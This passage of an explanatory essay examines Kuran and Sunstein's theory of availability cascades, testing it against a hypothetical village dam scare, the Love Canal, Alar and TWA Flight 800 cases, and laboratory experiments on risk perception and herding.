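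Cascades can also form among journalists, where readers don't see them. Kuran and Sunstein point out that a newspaper or television station may lose much of its audience if it holds back a frightening story that its rivals run, so each has a strong incentive to follow the others. If three newspapers carried the photograph, two of them because the first had, the villagers might respond independently of one another and still all be relying on one editor's decision.

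People with good information of their own have the least reason to copy others. Suppose ten villagers have worked on the dam. If seven of them become worried early, the photograph probably shows something serious. If eight of them stay calm while 58 people who know nothing about dams are alarmed, a cascade is more likely. But the workers may sound calm to protect their jobs. Kuran and Sunstein note that listeners discount reassurance from chemical manufacturers for a similar reason. Alarm among the workers would therefore be stronger evidence than calm.

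Finally, the evidence that started a surge sometimes turns out to be wrong. Suppose in July the newspaper admits its photograph shows a different dam. Villagers who were responding to the photograph should stop worrying. But in the 1992 model of informational cascades, people who were copying others would also change their minds easily, so a prompt fall in concern fits either explanation.

Concern that persists is more informative. Kuran and Sunstein argue that a belief spread by an availability cascade can survive after whatever set it off has been discredited. A villager who has stopped worrying sees that saying so would make him unpopular and probably change nobody's mind, so he keeps quiet or goes on sounding worried. Children who grow up in the village hear only that the dam is dangerous and sincerely believe it. If the anonymous survey falls back to ten in July while 60 villagers still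 call the dam unsafe in public, fear of disapproval is sustaining the alarm. If the survey stays at 60, the villagers either have other grounds for concern or are relying on one another's opinions. Hidden belief would also persist, because it never depended on the photograph, so this check works only if the March survey has already ruled it out.

### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

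Whether people already held a belief is a separate question from whether it is justified. Even if the March survey shows that 60 villagers were worried all along, the dam may still be sound. They might have inherited their fear from grandparents who remembered a flood elsewhere, or they might distrust the company.

People's private beliefs can be wrong even about their own health. Kuran and Sunstein cite the economist Amartya Sen's finding that Indian widows tended to consider themselves healthy and widowers unhealthy, although the widowers were far healthier by medical criteria. They recommend that policymakers pay attention to anonymous polls but warn that private opinion can be a poor basis for policy. On questions that few people know much about, they suggest, policymakers may learn more from the private views of an educated representative sample than from those of the whole population.

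A cascade can also spread a true belief. On the street where households tested their soil, cascades reached the right answer about 75 percent of the time. If one competent engineer notices that the dam is failing and the rest of the village copies her, they will all be right even though only she examined the wall.

When people judge the same evidence separately, their agreement is no more reliable than the evidence. Kuran and Sunstein describe the stories American media typically run at Christmas about suicides rising over the holidays. Each reader can come to believe this independently, but suicides are about as common in those weeks as at other times, and in some years slightly less common. Reporters may not have checked the information, which came from suicide hotlines that find it especially effective to ask for donations at that time of year. The villagers could make the same kind of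 mistake. If there is a one-in-five chance that the newspaper printed the wrong photograph, that chance stays the same even if 60 people study the photograph carefully and agree about what it shows.

Someone has to inspect the dam to find out whether it is safe. How the villagers came to worry about it matters most when nobody can inspect it, because the number of worried people may then be among the best evidence available.

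### Limits of the tests

The check on well-informed people assumes that they formed their opinions from their own evidence. Experts in a small field often have the same teachers, read the same papers and depend on one another for jobs, so their agreement may come from an older cascade. Kuran and Sunstein describe such a process among American lawyers. *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion, divided the profession into camps, and lawyers who disagreed with their own camp risked their reputations. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, members judged the decision partly, and perhaps largely, by what their colleagues seemed to believe. The example is only suggestive, because they concede that lawyers also choose which camp to join, and they offer no measurements.

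Fear of disapproval affects experts too. Kuran and Sunstein write that scientists may hesitate to question widely accepted data if the public will learn their names. Anonymity would help, but they add that scientists have their own biases and agendas. When events are especially hard to predict, experts with scientific models tend to be more overconfident than laypeople who realize how little they know. This is a particular problem for AI, because much expert concern is about systems nobody has built yet. Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they had little contact with one another and reached the same view by different routes.

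People adjust what they say to the listener, and anonymous surveys may not fully prevent this. In a study that Kuran and Sunstein cite, black respondents gave less liberal answers about police brutality and the fairness of the legal system when they believed the interviewer was white. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) found misreporting even in a private, anonymous online survey, and suggested that it was probably worse in most other surveys.

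Researchers have detected preference falsification, in which people misstate their real views, with a list experiment. Respondents say only how many statements on a list apply to them, and researchers compare the average count with that of a group whose list omits the sensitive statement. According to *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024), this method assumes that people answer truthfully once they have some privacy, although researchers use it where they expect people to lie. Recent studies cited in *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), a paper on authoritarian countries, suggest that preference falsification in those countries may be more limited than scholars commonly assume, and that direct questions sometimes work better than list experiments.

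A little shading would not matter much in the village. If the concern was hidden and one in five worried villagers denied it even on an anonymous form, the March count would be 48 instead of 60, which is still far from 10. Heavier shading would mislead the researcher. Suppose half of the 60 deny their concern in March but none do in June, because it has become respectable. The count then rises from 30 to 60, and 30 people seem to have changed their minds although nobody has. Or suppose that in a reputational cascade half of the 50 pretenders keep up the pretense on the form. The count then rises from 10 to 35, and 25 people seem to have been persuaded. In both cases, shading makes the surge look more like an informational cascade or a response to evidence than it was.

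People can answer a poll sincerely after forming their opinions in discussions where others hid what they thought. The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polls, in which participants discuss an issue for several days before an anonymous poll. Kuran and Sunstein objected that participants may censor themselves during the discussion, distorting what the others learn.

Behavior is sometimes a useful check on what people say. If many villagers quietly bought flood insurance before April, they were probably already worried. But Kuran and Sunstein think behavior can mislead too, because people also act to please others, and failing to act doesn't prove that concern is feigned. In the early 1980s American media were full of warnings about AIDS and unprotected sex between men, yet late in the decade a significant share of gay men still engaged in potentially fatal sexual practices.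 Kuran and Sunstein attribute this partly to sexual drives, the norms of the men's own circles and rationalization.

A single surge can also involve several processes in turn. Suppose the village has a reputational cascade, with 50 people feigning alarm in June. For the next year they hear almost nothing except that the dam is dangerous, and eventually they believe it. A researcher who surveyed the village in March and again a year later would find that private concern had risen from 10 to 60, and would have no sign that anyone had pretended.

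A surge can also begin with hidden belief and continue as a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein write that when a shock brings hidden doubts into the open, people who once spoke freely can become afraid to. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers had been worried all along and finally said so. If 20 of the 40 calm villagers then began to feign alarm, public alarm would reach 80 while private concern stayed at 60. An observer who looked at only the first or last months would see only one of the two processes, either the release of suppressed concern or people giving in to pressure.

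## Love Canal, Alar and Flight 800

No one anonymously surveyed the people involved in Kuran and Sunstein's three scares before the alarm started, so the best test for hidden beliefs is unavailable. Later research makes it possible to check how small the dangers were, and the details of each case give some indication of whether people were reacting to one another or to evidence.

### The waste under Love Canal

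Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the land to the local Board of Education for one dollar. A school and a playground soon stood on the site, with more than 200 houses nearby. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and stories spread of burned children, nauseating smells and black sludge. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but considered the levels harmless.

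Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, noticed frightening stories in the Niagara Falls Gazette that June. She went door to door with a petition and later became president of the Love Canal Homeowners Association. Kuran and Sunstein present her as a leading availability entrepreneur. She urged her neighbors to report every suspected health problem to doctors and officials, even a couple of extra pimples. In August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else if it could hurt them. Within weeks President Jimmy Carter had declared a federal emergency, and Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, had agreed to move the 239 families nearest the canal at state expense.

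A second evacuation followed in 1980. The Justice Department had commissioned a study that found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Somebody leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had examined it, and in May the New York Times put it on the front page. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage at the association's headquarters, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. A panel of experts that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious harm, but this had little effect.

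Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that the EPA had been drafting such a law before the publicity, but they think the publicity was crucial to its passage. They argue that the government could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year, at much less cost, by encouraging better diet and exercise. The public health researcher Richard Clapp (2009) writes in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that similar problems in other contaminated communities also prompted the congressional hearings that led to the law.

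### Neighbors, politicians and air readings

There is good evidence that people at Love Canal influenced one another. Kuran and Sunstein quote Gibbs's memoir, in which neighbors stand in little groups "talking and wondering and worrying." But according to the same passage, the neighbors all had air readings from their own homes, so they were also discussing those measurements.

Other evidence came before the campaign. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) reports that residents had complained about odors since the late 1950s. The state began testing air and soil in March 1978, three months before Gibbs took up the issue. It also studied the health of the 239 families around the canal and found more reproductive problems among the women, according to the Center for Health, Environment and Justice's *Love Canal Factpack*. Gibbs founded the center,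 so it is not a neutral source, but if the dates are right, part of the alarm was a response to official findings.

There is less evidence that people pretended to be afraid. Kuran and Sunstein write that people who questioned the alarming data at Love Canal risked fierce criticism and that some officials stayed silent, but they name no resident who acted afraid in public while privately feeling calm.

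Politicians' motives are better documented. In the Center for Health, Environment and Justice's *Everyone's Backyard* (2008), Gibbs described how residents made Love Canal an election issue. They handed out flyers at the governor's $1,000-a-plate fundraisers in 1978 and put similar pressure on Carter during his 1980 campaign. Carter may well have paid for the second relocation to avoid losing votes, but this is ordinary democratic pressure from a small group of voters who organized effectively, whatever the source of their fear.

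### What happened to the residents

In 1999 Kuran and Sunstein wrote that the contamination at Love Canal, "assuming it occurred," had never been shown to pose a significant risk to anyone, and that state follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends. For the second claim they cited a booklet on unfounded health scares from the American Council on Science and Health, a group that regularly disputes such scares. The state began its long-term study of former residents only in 1996, and the main results appeared a decade after the article.

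The contamination did occur. Investigators who took more than 800 air samples from 400 houses in 1978 found the highest levels of two of the chemicals in the homes nearest the landfill. The state also kept blood samples that residents gave while they still lived there. Researchers later tested these for eight chemicals from the dump and detected three of them in most people, with higher levels of two in those who had lived closest. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) describes these results. Kuran and Sunstein relied on a 1982 EPA report that found "no evidence of environmental contamination" in 6,000 samples, but many of those samples came from an area that people had already left, so the samples are weak evidence about what the nearest families breathed in 1978.

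The follow-up study started with 6,181 people whom the state had interviewed between 1978 and 1982. Researchers traced almost all of them through death records, driver's license files and similar sources, and compared them with people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City. A ratio of 1 in the table means the residents fared the same as the comparison group. If the interval on the right includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance.

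| Outcome through 1996 | Cases | Ratio to the rest of the state | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 725 | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 126 | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from accidents, suicide and other external causes | 62 | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 304 | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 23 | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 12 | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

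The former residents died and developed cancer at about the same rate as other New Yorkers. The excess of fatal heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared the residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it may reflect regional differences in health or in how doctors record causes of death. The excess of deaths from accidents and suicide remained. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out that chemicals had damaged people's nervous systems, or that years of stress had contributed, including stress from the investigations and the relocation itself. If stress was responsible, the crisis caused some of these deaths, which would fit Kuran and Sunstein's view that alarm can do harm. The researchers also made many comparisons, and some would have shown an excess by chance.

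The cancer figures show how little we can learn about rare diseases from a study of this size. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reports 23 bladder cancers, compared with about 16 expected from the state's rates. The seven extra cases could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a doubling of the risk. Among people who had played or swum near the waste as children, the rate of bladder and kidney cancer was 17 times as high, but this figure is based on only two cases. Studies elsewhere have linked bladder cancer to similar chemicals, which makes a real effect somewhat more plausible.

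The center that Gibbs founded called the state's study a whitewash. It objected that the state's cancer registry could not supply cases from before 1979, that twelve women on one street had reported breast cancer in 1978 and 1979, and that the study ignored illnesses among people who had left New York. The registry objection is sound, and Gensburg and colleagues concede it. They estimate that their group included about 95 percent of the people who lived there in the 1970s but only 60 percent of those from the 1960s, so it may be missing some of the residents with the heaviest exposure. The objection about people who left is weaker, because the overall ratio hardly changed when the researchers assumed that they developed cancer as often as those who stayed. Breast cancer was less common among the women in the study than in the rest of the state, with 42 cases and a ratio of 0.82.

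The strongest evidence of harm concerns births. Austin and colleagues identified 1,799 live births between 1960 and 1996 to 980 women who had lived near the canal. Babies born there before the relocation were significantly more likely to be premature than other babies in the state. Children conceived there were also less likely to be boys. Among boys born from 1983 on, birth defects were more common than expected, though the difference could be due to chance. The state has no registry data on defects before 1983, so this comparison leaves out the births that caused the most alarm. The center says that 56 percent of the children born at Love Canal in 1978 and 1979 had birth defects. Austin and colleagues note that early studies that found high rates of defects relied on volunteers and parents' reports.

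State researchers suspected a problem with pregnancies at the time. *Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes in the Love Canal Area* (Vianna, Polan and colleagues, 1980), a provisional draft dated the month before the hostage-taking, presented miscarriage and low birth weight as possible early signs of chemical poisoning. Two studies in the mid-1980s found no general excess of underweight babies but found one among owners of "wet" homes, which stood on ground that might have carried chemicals from the dump. Moving pregnant women away was therefore a reasonable precaution, even though much of the other evidence was poor.

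The chromosome study that prompted the second evacuation was as bad as Kuran and Sunstein thought. It tested a small number of volunteers without a control group, and the laboratory staff knew whose samples they were examining. A better study compared residents with people in another Niagara County neighborhood and found no excess chromosome damage.

The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, treated the follow-up as proof that skeptics had been right, while Clapp argued that the people in the study, whose median age in 1996 was under 50, were still too young for a final verdict. The results rule out the catastrophe many residents feared, since overall deaths were very unlikely to have been more than about 12 percent above normal. They also contradict the claim that no abnormal health trends existed. It is harder to judge whether the evacuation was worthwhile,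 because the study followed people who had left and so cannot show how they would have fared if they had stayed another twenty years.

### Whether the clean-ups were worth the money

By 2005, Superfund had cost the federal government about $35 billion, and work remained unfinished at about half of its nearly 1,600 sites, according to *Does Hazardous Waste Matter*. Economists have tried to measure the benefits through house prices, reasoning that people will pay more to live near a clean site than a dirty one.

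*Does Hazardous Waste Matter* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2005), the first version of that paper, compared the areas around the first 400 sites on the EPA's priority list with those around 290 sites that had narrowly missed it. The EPA had scored each site for danger and listed those above a cutoff. Sites just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar, so the clean-up is the most likely reason for any later difference in house prices. Nearly two decades after the listed sites became eligible for clean-up, the differences were small and statistically insignificant. The average clean-up cost $43 million, and Greenstone and Gallagher concluded that the benefits to local homeowners were far smaller.

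Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011), in *Does Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites Raise Housing Values*, thought that the census tracts used in the earlier paper, which typically contain a few thousand people, were too large. With data on individual blocks, they found large benefits, but only in the immediate neighborhood of the site. Cassidy, Hill and Ma, in *Who Benefits from Hazardous Waste Cleanups*, later studied clean-ups under a different federal law and also found significant but localized price increases, mostly among cheaper homes.

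These findings are compatible. Suppose a tract has 1,500 houses and a clean-up raises the value of the nearest 100 by 15 percent. The typical price in the tract will hardly change, although the owners of those 100 houses gain a lot. If each house was worth $150,000, the total gain would be $2.25 million, or about a twentieth of the cost of an average clean-up. So Superfund can bring real local benefits and still be a poor investment, as long as house prices capture most of what a clean-up is worth.

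House prices may not accurately measure the benefits of cleaning up a dump. Buyers can only pay to avoid dangers they know about, and economists at Duke University have pointed out that people move in response to a clean-up, which simple methods of estimating those benefits cannot account for. Prices also cannot show whether a fear was justified. If a cascade had convinced people that a harmless dump was deadly, cleaning it up would still raise prices by reassuring them.

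Studies of infants avoid this problem. In *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (2011), Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti examined births from 1989 to 2003 in five large states. They compared mothers who lived within two kilometers of a Superfund site with mothers who lived two to five kilometers away, before and after the clean-up. Before the clean-up, babies born near a site were 20 to 25 percent more likely to have congenital anomalies. *Birth Weight Reduction Associated with Residence near a Hazardous Waste Landfill* covers 25 years of births near another dump. In 1971–1975, when exposure was probably highest, full-term babies born closest to it weighed 192 grams less on average than babies in the comparison area and had about five times the odds of low birth weight.

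These results make it hard to maintain that dumps of this kind were harmless. But Kuran and Sunstein's comparison with deadlier, neglected risks still holds. Smoking alone killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and no study of waste sites has found a toll close to that.

### Apples and cancer

Alar was the trade name of daminozide, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees to keep the fruit from dropping early. It contains a little UDMH and produces more when heated, as when apples are made into juice or applesauce. Kuran and Sunstein call Alar a pesticide and speculate about how well its substitutes killed pests, but NRDC's *All About Alar* points out that it was a growth regulator.

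In February 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, published *Intolerable Risk*, a study of 23 chemicals on fruit and vegetables that young children often eat. A public relations firm gave the television program *60 Minutes* the exclusive story, and the program showed a red apple overlaid with a skull and crossbones. The host called Alar the most potent cancer-causing chemical in the food supply. Newspapers, magazines and talk shows took up the story, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group to campaign against pesticides.

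Schools stopped serving apples, shops removed them, and frightened parents called doctors and poison-control centers. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the US Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. At the growers' request, Alar's manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling it in the United States before the end of the year. The growers sued CBS, which broadcast *60 Minutes*, and lost because they could not prove that the program's statements were false.

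The Alar scare is the clearest example of a planned availability campaign in Kuran and Sunstein's article. They quote the campaign's aim to repeat its message in so many outlets that the average consumer could not avoid it, until the story would "achieve a life of its own." It is less clear what made people afraid. *60 Minutes* had a very large audience, and a mother who threw out her apple juice after watching it was reacting to the program, whatever her neighbors thought. By Kuran and Sunstein's definition, millions of such reactions are not a cascade. They argue that reputational pressure played a part because no official wants to seem careless about children's health. This is plausible for school administrators, but they name no official who privately doubted the danger.

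### What the NRDC had estimated

According to Kuran and Sunstein, the NRDC predicted that between 4,700 and 6,200 preschool children, or about one in 4,200 exposed to Alar, would develop cancer by age six. This is wrong in two ways.

The NRDC's figure referred to cancers at any age. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that between 5,500 and 6,200 children might get cancer "sometime in their lives" because of what they ate before they were six. The figure is easy to misread as childhood cancers, since the NRDC's own summary refers to potential harm to children "during the first 6 years of life from exposure" to the chemicals. Thousands of small children with cancer would be an obvious catastrophe, but the same number of extra cancers spread over 70 years would be impossible to notice. Bill Jordan, an EPA official, pointed out that one in four of the 20 million American children under six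 would get cancer anyway, which is five million people, or about a thousand times as many as the NRDC attributed to Alar.

The range also mixes two estimates. The total of 5,500 to 6,200 cases covered eight pesticides together. A second Los Angeles Times article, a month later, reported that the NRDC claimed about 4,800 cases for Alar alone. That is about one in 4,200 among 20 million children.

How many cancers Alar would cause depended on several assumptions, as the table shows for 20 million children.

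| Estimate for Alar | One cancer for every | Cancers among 20 million children |
|---|---|---|
| NRDC, 1989 | 4,200 children | about 4,800 |
| The same, with other data on how strongly the chemical causes cancer | 42,000 | about 480 |
| EPA, 1989 | 111,000 | about 180 |
| EPA, later analysis | 250,000 | about 80 |

The largest difference came from the NRDC's higher estimate of UDMH's potency, which was based on animal tests. Replacing that estimate reduces the number of cancers by a factor of ten. Much of the rest came from assumptions about children. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the NRDC, states that the EPA's calculations treated the whole population as adults and relied on a 1977 survey of eating habits. The NRDC used a smaller survey from 1985. Young children eat a lot of apple products for their size, so an average over all ages understates their exposure. The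 article puts the EPA's estimate at 45 cancers per million people, five times the figure that Kuran and Sunstein attribute to the agency. The two figures probably cover different groups or periods of exposure, so comparisons between the NRDC and the EPA depend heavily on which is used.

All of these figures extrapolate from rodents that received enormous doses. In one test of UDMH, 80 percent of the male mice died early from poisoning rather than cancer, according to the American Council on Science and Health, and the EPA acknowledged that this made the study questionable. In its history of the scare, the council also criticizes a 1973 study for giving animals several times the maximum dose they could tolerate (American Council on Science and Health, 2009). Kuran and Sunstein report that a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

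### The defense of the warning

Kuran and Sunstein mention in a footnote that some scientists disagreed. David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the Washington Post in 1998 that the Alar episode rested on "solid science." Rall had directed the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences for nearly two decades and founded the government program that tests chemicals on animals. In a letter in EWG's *Pesticide Industry Propaganda*, he maintained that animal tests validly predict cancer in people. In 1996, the journalist Elliott Negin argued in the Columbia Journalism Review that the scare was justified and that reporters had accepted the industry's account of it.

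The order of events supports the defenders on one point, because regulators had decided against Alar before the public panicked. According to the American Council on Science and Health, the EPA ordered growers on February 1, 1989, weeks before the broadcast, to phase out Alar by July 1990. The council has no reason to help the NRDC's case. *How 'Bout Them Apples*, from EWG, an environmental group that campaigns against pesticides, adds that the government banned Alar two years after the broadcast, when parents were no longer upset, because of an "unacceptable cancer risk." The panic sped up Alar's withdrawal and caused most of the growers' losses.

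The NRDC also won the argument that regulators should calculate children's exposure separately. A scientific panel reported in 1993 on pesticides in children's food, and the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1993) wrote that its recommendations matched what the NRDC had been trying to say with Alar as an example. This agreement did not confirm the estimate of 4,800 cancers, which now looks far too high.

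Even the EPA's lowest estimate, one cancer per 250,000 children, is four times the one-in-a-million risk that American regulators often treat as negligible. Kuran and Sunstein call it "doubtless a nontrivial risk." They object mainly to the cost of the panic. They also suggest that higher apple prices may have harmed children's health by leading them to eat fewer apples, but give no figures for this. On the evidence, Alar was a small risk that the government was already removing, and a campaign made it look about sixty times larger than the EPA eventually estimated.

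### Flight 800

TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Many Americans suspected a bomb or a missile. The government quickly tightened airport security and set up a White House commission, which proposed extensive measures against terrorism after only 45 days. President Bill Clinton signed most of them into law within a month. Kuran and Sunstein put the direct cost to taxpayers at $400 million a year and the total, including costs to passengers and airlines, at apparently more than $6 billion. They thought the measures might even cause deaths, because flying became more expensive and inconvenient and some travelers would drive instead, which is much more dangerous.

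When Kuran and Sunstein wrote, the cause of the crash was unknown. Investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage and found nothing that implicated a bomb or missile. In 2000 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that vapor in a fuel tank had exploded. It was not certain what had ignited the vapor, but thought the most likely cause was a short circuit that sent excess voltage into the tank through the fuel gauge wiring. Kuran and Sunstein were therefore right that terrorism had not caused the crash.

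Their account of what officials believed is weaker. They write that there were "indications" that officials did not believe the terrorism claims and only pretended to take them seriously because denials would have seemed callous, but they cite no survey or memoir for this. In the summer of 1996, investigators had reason to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, because laboratories had found traces of explosives on a few pieces of wreckage. The safety board later concluded that the traces did not come from an explosion on the plane, but nobody could have known that within 45 days. Some officials may have exaggerated their concern, and others may have been uncertain.

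The case also shows how one fear can crowd out another. In December 1996 the safety board urged the Federal Aviation Administration to reduce flammable vapor in fuel tanks. The agency did not adopt a general rule on this until 2008, whereas the government adopted new security measures within about three months of the crash. Engineering changes to thousands of aircraft take longer than additional baggage checks. Even so, the public demanded protection from terrorism, and few people outside the industry demanded it from fuel tank explosions, the actual cause of the crash.

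It is harder to say whether the security measures of 1996 were a waste. A mistaken belief about one crash had drawn attention to a real threat, terrorism against American aviation. But the measures were mostly designed to keep bombs off planes, and they did not stop the hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people with four airliners five years later.

### How the cases were chosen

Kuran and Sunstein explain in a footnote that they chose examples in which regulation seemed to result from a cascade rather than sound evidence. They add that their general argument does not depend on these examples, and that a reader who thinks the evidence justified the response in one case disagrees only with their interpretation of that case.

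This is correct about the mechanism, since a cascade can also spread a justified fear. But the article also claims that such cascades cause enough bad policy to require new institutions, and that depends on how often alarms are mistaken. Three cases chosen because they looked like mistakes cannot show how often that happens. Similarly, a doctor's account of three patients whose chest pain turned out to be indigestion would show that chest pain can be harmless, but not how often it is.

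The choice of cases also affects the diagnosis of a cascade. Part of the reason to think that people at Love Canal influenced one another is that there seemed to be so little to fear. Kuran and Sunstein ask why "millions of Americans fell victim to exactly the same delusion" and infer that people influenced one another's perceptions. If the premature births were real, the premise of a delusion is partly wrong, because some residents were responding to a real problem. A test of the theory would need cases chosen without regard to whether the danger was real, including some in which an alarming story drew little notice.

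Kuran and Sunstein's accounts of Love Canal and Alar are not independent, because both rely heavily on *But Is It True?*, a 1995 book by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that was skeptical of many environmental scares. They checked it against Gibbs's memoirs and other works, but they treated estimates as absurd where Wildavsky did. Readers who cite their article as evidence about Alar may therefore be repeating Wildavsky's judgment at third hand. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge a related problem in another footnote, where they jokingly plead guilty to exploiting the reader's availability heuristic by opening with vivid examples.

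### How often alarms are false

In 2013, however, the European Environment Agency published a review by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner of a much larger set of cases, 88 that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concluded that only four were clear examples of governments regulating a danger that did not exist: southern leaf blight (a corn disease), saccharin, food irradiation and the American campaign against swine flu in 1976. They judged most of the others to be real risks, cases that science had not settled, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

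The reviewers accepted four of the critics' 88 accusations of false alarm, which is less than 5 percent. The proportion of all warnings that prove false could be lower, since the critics had no reason to list warnings that everyone agreed were correct. It could also be higher if the critics missed many forgotten false alarms.

The count also depends on how the reviewers classified doubtful cases. If a chemical is banned and scientists still disagree about it decades later, Hansen and Tickner do not count the ban as a false alarm, but a company that lost its market might. They also leave out alarms that led to no regulation, which is reasonable in a study of regulators' mistakes but would omit much of what matters in a study of public fear. A scare can ruin farmers without any new law, as the broadcast on Alar nearly did. The review appeared in a series called *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*,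 which was mostly about governments that ignored warnings for too long. Its editors chose cases to show this, just as Kuran and Sunstein chose theirs to illustrate overreaction.

Neither collection can show how much weight a new alarm deserves. To find out, researchers would have to list every warning that scientists, campaigners or journalists issued in a given period, before anyone knew which were correct, record which ones set off a surge of public concern, and follow them all for decades. If the warnings that caused a surge turned out to be true less often than the others, a surge would be a reason for doubt. If there was no difference, a surge would not be evidence for or against the danger.

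## Experiments on how fear spreads between people

Researchers can test on a small scale how hearing from other people affects fear, by randomly assigning who hears what from whom. Historians of Love Canal cannot find out how frightened the residents would have been if they had never talked to their neighbors. Psychologists and economists have mostly tested Kuran and Sunstein's theory one part at a time, and some of the experiments predate it.

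### Judging risks by remembered examples

Tversky and Kahneman published their main experiments on availability in 1973. In one, people heard a recorded list of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners tried to write down every name they remembered, and on average they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and 8 of the 20 others. People apparently judged how many names of each sex they had heard by how many they could recall.

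This left unclear whether people go by the number of examples they recall or by how easily the examples come. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two by asking some people to describe six occasions when they had behaved assertively and others to describe twelve. The second group came up with more examples but found the task harder, and rated themselves as less assertive than the first group did. Ease seems to have counted for more than number, which may help explain why one vivid story can frighten people more than a long list of cases.

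In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often 41 causes of death occurred. People had a rough idea of which causes were common, but they overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly 15 times as many, and that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

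People generally overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. This is weak evidence for the availability heuristic, because people who are unsure tend to guess toward the middle, and that alone would produce the same pattern. Their errors about particular causes are better evidence. Slovic and Barbara Combs later counted articles in two newspapers and found that the causes people overestimated were often the ones the papers covered heavily. This does not show that the coverage caused the errors, since editors and readers may find the same deaths interesting.

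Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann tested the role of the media more directly in 2012. In two studies, students judged how risky various cancers and other causes of death seemed and how many people they killed. The researchers compared several explanations of these judgments, including how many cases the students knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances, how often they had come across the risk in the media, and how much dread it aroused. Cases among people the students knew predicted their judgments best, and the media played a negligible role. Feelings such as dread mattered more for judgments of risk than for estimates of deaths.

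This is awkward for Kuran and Sunstein, who give newspapers and television a large role in starting cascades. It suggests that a sick neighbor at Love Canal would have raised more concern than an article about the dump. But the students were judging causes of death they had many chances to encounter. Nobody has a friend who died in a nuclear war or in a disaster caused by an AI system beyond human control, so people can judge those dangers only from what others tell them, in person or through the press.

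### Following other people's guesses

The standard laboratory test of informational cascades comes from Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters secretly chose one of two urns, one with two light balls and one dark ball, the other with two dark and one light. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball privately, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from, earning money if they were right. Each ball had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right urn. If the first two participants both announced the light urn, a third who drew a dark ball was more likely to be right by ignoring it and agreeing with them. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier guesses were lopsided enough for the theory to predict one.

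Later experiments suggested that people are less willing to follow others. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind and identified the situations where participants would have earned more by going against their own ball. Most of the time, they stuck with it. The average participant followed the others only when the odds that the ball was misleading were better than 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. The third participant in Anderson and Holt's experiment faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 if the first two guessed according to their own draws.

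Part of this apparent reluctance came from the way Weizsäcker measured it. He calculated the best choice from how often each guess had been right in the data, so luck could distort the result when few rounds had the same history. In four sets of experiments, his method implied that the first participant, who had seen only one ball, might do better by guessing against it. *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on his paper, repeated the analysis with the true probabilities. It covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, with about 95 percent of the decisions taken from the same data.

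Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that participants followed others 60 percent of the time when doing so would have earned them more on average, compared with the 44 percent Weizsäcker found. People began to follow when the chance that their own ball was misleading reached about 61 percent, or odds of 1.6 to 1. They still relied too much on their own evidence, which they followed 92 percent of the time when that was the right choice. In situations where they should have followed others, they earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid, so their mistakes cost them little.

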